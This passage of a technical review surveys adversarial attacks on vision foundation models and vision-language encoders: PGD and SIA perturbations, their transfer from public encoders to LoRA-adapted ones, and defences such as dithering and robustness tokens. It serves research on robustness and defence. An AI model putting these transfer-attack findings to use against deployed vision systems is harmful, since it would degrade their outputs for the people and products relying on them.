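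| Average pixel change | Caption score (CIDEr) | Yes/no questions | Counting questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131.4 | 95.9% | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 1.4 grey levels | 33.0 | 83.4% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| 2.6 grey levels | 16.4 | 76.0% | 38.7% | 41.6% |
| 4.5 grey levels | 3.6 | 67.5% | 25.6% | 28.5% |

The yes/no figures look better than they are, because guessing would get about half of a balanced set right.

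A later experiment by much of the same group shows that the choice of attack matters even when the objective stays the same. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) again pushed SigLIP's output away from its clean value, changing no pixel by more than three grey levels. PGD lowered accuracy on the "other" questions from 77.1% to 51.8%. SIA, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, lowered it to 32.7%. On DINOv2, PGD had been at least as damaging as SIA on all four tasks. SIA may have moved SigLIP's tokens further, or in directions that affect the language model more. The paper doesn't give the distances needed to distinguish these explanations.

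Different tasks also depend on different parts of a representation. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) points out that classification compresses an image into one vector, whereas depth estimation has to preserve spatial relations among pixels. The same shift in a representation may therefore harm one task more than the other.

In defect detection, shifted representations can make sound regions look more defective and defects look less so, which is worse than making the detector unreliable. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied detectors that store DINOv2 patch tokens from a few pictures of faultless products and score each patch of a new picture by its distance to the nearest stored token. This distance gives an attacker poor gradients because the nearest token keeps changing.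 Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distance and attacked through it. The attack moved tokens of sound regions away from the stored tokens and tokens of defects towards them.

They then added a defence that shifts the picture by a few pixels several times, corrects the tokens with another small network and takes the median score. With four reference pictures per product, a defective item had a 97.7% chance of scoring higher than a sound one on clean images and a 76.2% chance under PGD at 8/255. For screws, the chance under attack was only 24%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the defended detector usually ranked sound screws as more suspicious than defective ones.

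### Ordinary edits and borrowed weights

Encoders are also sensitive to image edits that aren't adversarial. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six encoders from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. They judged the embeddings generally non-robust and found that the edits lowered accuracy on downstream tasks.

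Pulfer and colleagues' DINOv2 results look more reassuring. Doubling the brightness lowered classification accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.3%, and JPEG compression lowered it to 95.8%. Accuracy can stay high even when an embedding moves noticeably, because the embedding may not cross the boundary between two classes. Image search is more sensitive, because even a small movement can change the order of the results.

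Public weights make a deliberate attack easier. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on three original encoders and tried them on versions that had received further training. Some versions had a new head only. Others used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and adds small trainable matrices, here to the queries and values. The figures are accuracies on attacked Imagenette pictures:

| Original encoder | New head only | LoRA | All weights retrained |
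|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

If a company adapts a public encoder with LoRA, attackers who have never seen the adapted model can still attack it with perturbations computed on the public encoder. Retraining all the weights stops most of these perturbations, but the retrained encoder isn't necessarily robust, because an attacker who obtained its weights could compute new perturbations.

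Full retraining is often impractical inside a vision-language model, where it can make the encoder less compatible with the language model. Belousov and colleagues therefore tried to remove the perturbation from the image before encoding it. Their filter rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels, a printing technique called Floyd–Steinberg dithering. When the filter used three levels and was followed by a blur, DINOv2 correctly classified 90.8% of clean images and 79.6% of images attacked with SIA. Without the filter, it correctly classified only 0.4% of the attacked images.

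They also tested an attacker who knows about the dithering, and accuracy fell only to 77.3%. This attack was probably too weak. As described, it includes the rounding but not the blur, a simple linear operation that an attacker could easily include. When the attack rounded the image at every step, its gradients were apparently poor, because even the undefended model still classified 91.6% of the images correctly, compared with 0.4% under the ordinary attack.

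*Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds learned tokens to the encoder's input. An attack turned DINOv2's features almost at right angles to the clean ones, but the features stayed much closer when the tokens were added. However, the defence assumes that the tokens are secret, and the attacks did not take them into account.

### Would reading from an earlier layer be safer?

If differences grow with depth, a head that reads an earlier layer might pick up less of the disturbance. There is some evidence that earlier layers work better on unfamiliar images. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the class token of a ViT with 86 million parameters and tested them on 11 sets of images. The last layers gave the best results when the ViT was first fine-tuned on the images in question, but without fine-tuning, middle layers did better on images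 unlike the training data.

The table also compares positions inside a layer. The standard position is the residual stream after the layer, while the last column uses the MLP's 3,072 hidden values after the nonlinear function. Each figure comes from the best layer for that position.

| Images | Residual stream | Hidden MLP values |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with motion blur | 67.8% | 71.2% |
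| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| Sketches | 33.0% | 34.9% |

Probes on the hidden values are the most accurate on the harder sets. The larger number of values doesn't explain this by itself, because there are also 3,072 values just before the nonlinear function, and a probe there reached only 58.8% on noisy images. Those values are linear combinations of the 768 normalised ones, so they give a linear probe no new information.

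The link to distribution shift is weaker than it sounds, because Odonnat and colleagues ranked the datasets by how well a fine-tuned model did on them. A "strong shift" in their ranking could also be a hard task. Middle layers can be better for other reasons too. In *Large Vision Models can solve mental rotation problems* (2025), they outperformed the final layers of ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 at recognising rotated objects.

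Natural shift is also not an attack. Fog and blur are the same whichever layer the system reads, whereas an attacker can aim at the layer in use. Suppose a linear head reads layer $\ell$ and the correct class leads another class by $m_\ell$. Let $w_\ell$ be the difference between the two classes' weights and $G_\ell$ the Jacobian from the pixels to that layer. To first order, the shortest perturbation that closes the lead has the length

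$$\rho_\ell = \frac{m_\ell}{\|G_\ell^\top w_\ell\|_2}$$

Reading from an earlier layer helps only if the sensitivity falls by a larger factor than the lead. For example, if the last layer has a lead of 5 and a sensitivity of 10, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 5/10 = 0.5. If a middle layer has a lead of 1 and a sensitivity of 4, a length of 1/4 = 0.25 is enough, so the middle layer is easier to attack even though it amplifies perturbations less.

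A smaller lead in early layers is a realistic concern, because Krishna Kumar's probes of ViT-B/16 were less accurate at predicting the class from the class token in early layers than in the last one. Islam and colleagues found only small differences in early layers, but their attack targeted the final class token, so their result doesn't settle the question. Perturbations aimed at middle layers have done severe damage in vision-language models.

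Early layers can be more dependable after robust training. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) replaced parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder, step by step, with the corresponding parts of encoders fine-tuned on attacked images. Replacing the shallow layers provided most of the robustness to AutoAttack at 4/255, and replacing later ones added little. The robust encoders' first block also had little in common with any layer of ordinary CLIP. This suggests that training changed what the first layers compute, so the result gives no reason to trust the early layers of an ordinary encoder.

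Odonnat and colleagues trained a probe at every layer. Answering the question would also require attacking each probe separately, through all the layers below it, using the same pixel budget for each.

### Do depth and size change the picture?

The number of layers alone doesn't predict how much a perturbation grows in total. A deeper network has more layers in which the perturbation can grow, but each layer may amplify it less. For example, 12 layers that each multiply a perturbation by 1.2 enlarge it 8.9-fold, and so do 24 layers that each multiply it by about 1.095.

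Krishna Kumar took the tokens of one clean image in ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, subtracted their mean and measured how similar they are to each other. He describes three phases: a sharp drop at the start, a long plateau of low similarity and a rise in the last few layers.

| Model | Layers | Layers on the plateau | Length of position embedding divided by length of patch embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
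| ViT-S/16 | 12 | 6 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 12 | 1.20 |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 | 14 | 1.69 |

He concludes that extra depth mainly lengthens the plateau. But the plateaus in ViT-S and ViT-B differ by six layers even though the models have the same depth. By his threshold, the plateau takes up all of ViT-B, which leaves no room for the other two phases.

Position embeddings affect comparisons of how much perturbations grow in different models. They are identical in the clean and attacked runs, so adding them lengthens the clean vector without changing the difference between the runs. If they are at right angles to the patch embeddings, this reduces the relative change before layer 0 by about 18% in ViT-S and by about half in ViT-L. A larger model could then show more relative growth simply because it starts from a lower value.

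Krishna Kumar also compared how well one can reconstruct the original patches from all the tokens together and from each token alone. In ViT-L, the advantage of using all the tokens rose more than fourfold over the second half of the network, which suggests that tokens mix increasingly strongly. Strong mixing could spread a local disturbance, but it could also average out unrelated ones. He didn't test any perturbations, so the three phases don't show which model is more robust.

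Direct comparisons of attacked DINOv2 models of different sizes disagree. The second column gives Pulfer and colleagues' results for easy image searches without a defence. The third gives Belousov and colleagues' results for searches under SIA with three-level dithering and no blur. The last gives the chance that Khan and Krawczyk's defended detector scores a defective item higher than a sound one.

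| DINOv2 model | Search, no defence | Search, dithering | Defect detection, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14 | 0.6% | 72.0% | 76.2% |
| ViT-B/14 | 1.6% | 82.8% | 68.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 1.0% | 88.9% | 69.8% |
| ViT-G/14 | 7.4% | | |

Without a defence, the first three models perform so poorly under attack that they can't be ranked. Smaller attack budgets, at which some searches still succeed, would be more informative. The largest model did slightly better, which doesn't support the idea that depth makes networks more fragile.

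Larger models scored higher with dithering. Part of that lead existed before the attack, since clean search scores without dithering rose from 84.5% for ViT-S to 88.9% for ViT-L. Dithering itself also lowered the larger models' scores less. Their higher scores may therefore reflect a greater tolerance for dithered images, and may provide little evidence about how a perturbation grows inside the models.

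In defect detection, the smallest model, ViT-S, did best. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that larger encoders amplify small changes through their deeper stacks of layers. However, the largest drop in detection, eight points, is between ViT-S and ViT-B, which both have 12 layers. ViT-L has twice as many layers as ViT-B but scored slightly higher. It did worse than ViT-B at locating the defects, so depth may play some part there. ViT-S features also seem to suit this kind of detector better on clean images, which could explain some of its advantage.

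Size helps more consistently against random changes, though not always. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested models on images with randomly altered hue, saturation, contrast and brightness. For CLIP encoders trained on the same two billion images, the average failure rate was 9.4% with ViT-B/16 and 6.5% with ViT-L/14. Among ordinary ViTs with 32-pixel patches, the larger model failed more often, at 12.0% compared with 10.3%. For optimised attacks, the training method probably matters more than size. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that robust fine-tuning of CLIP's image encoder also works for the very large ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14.
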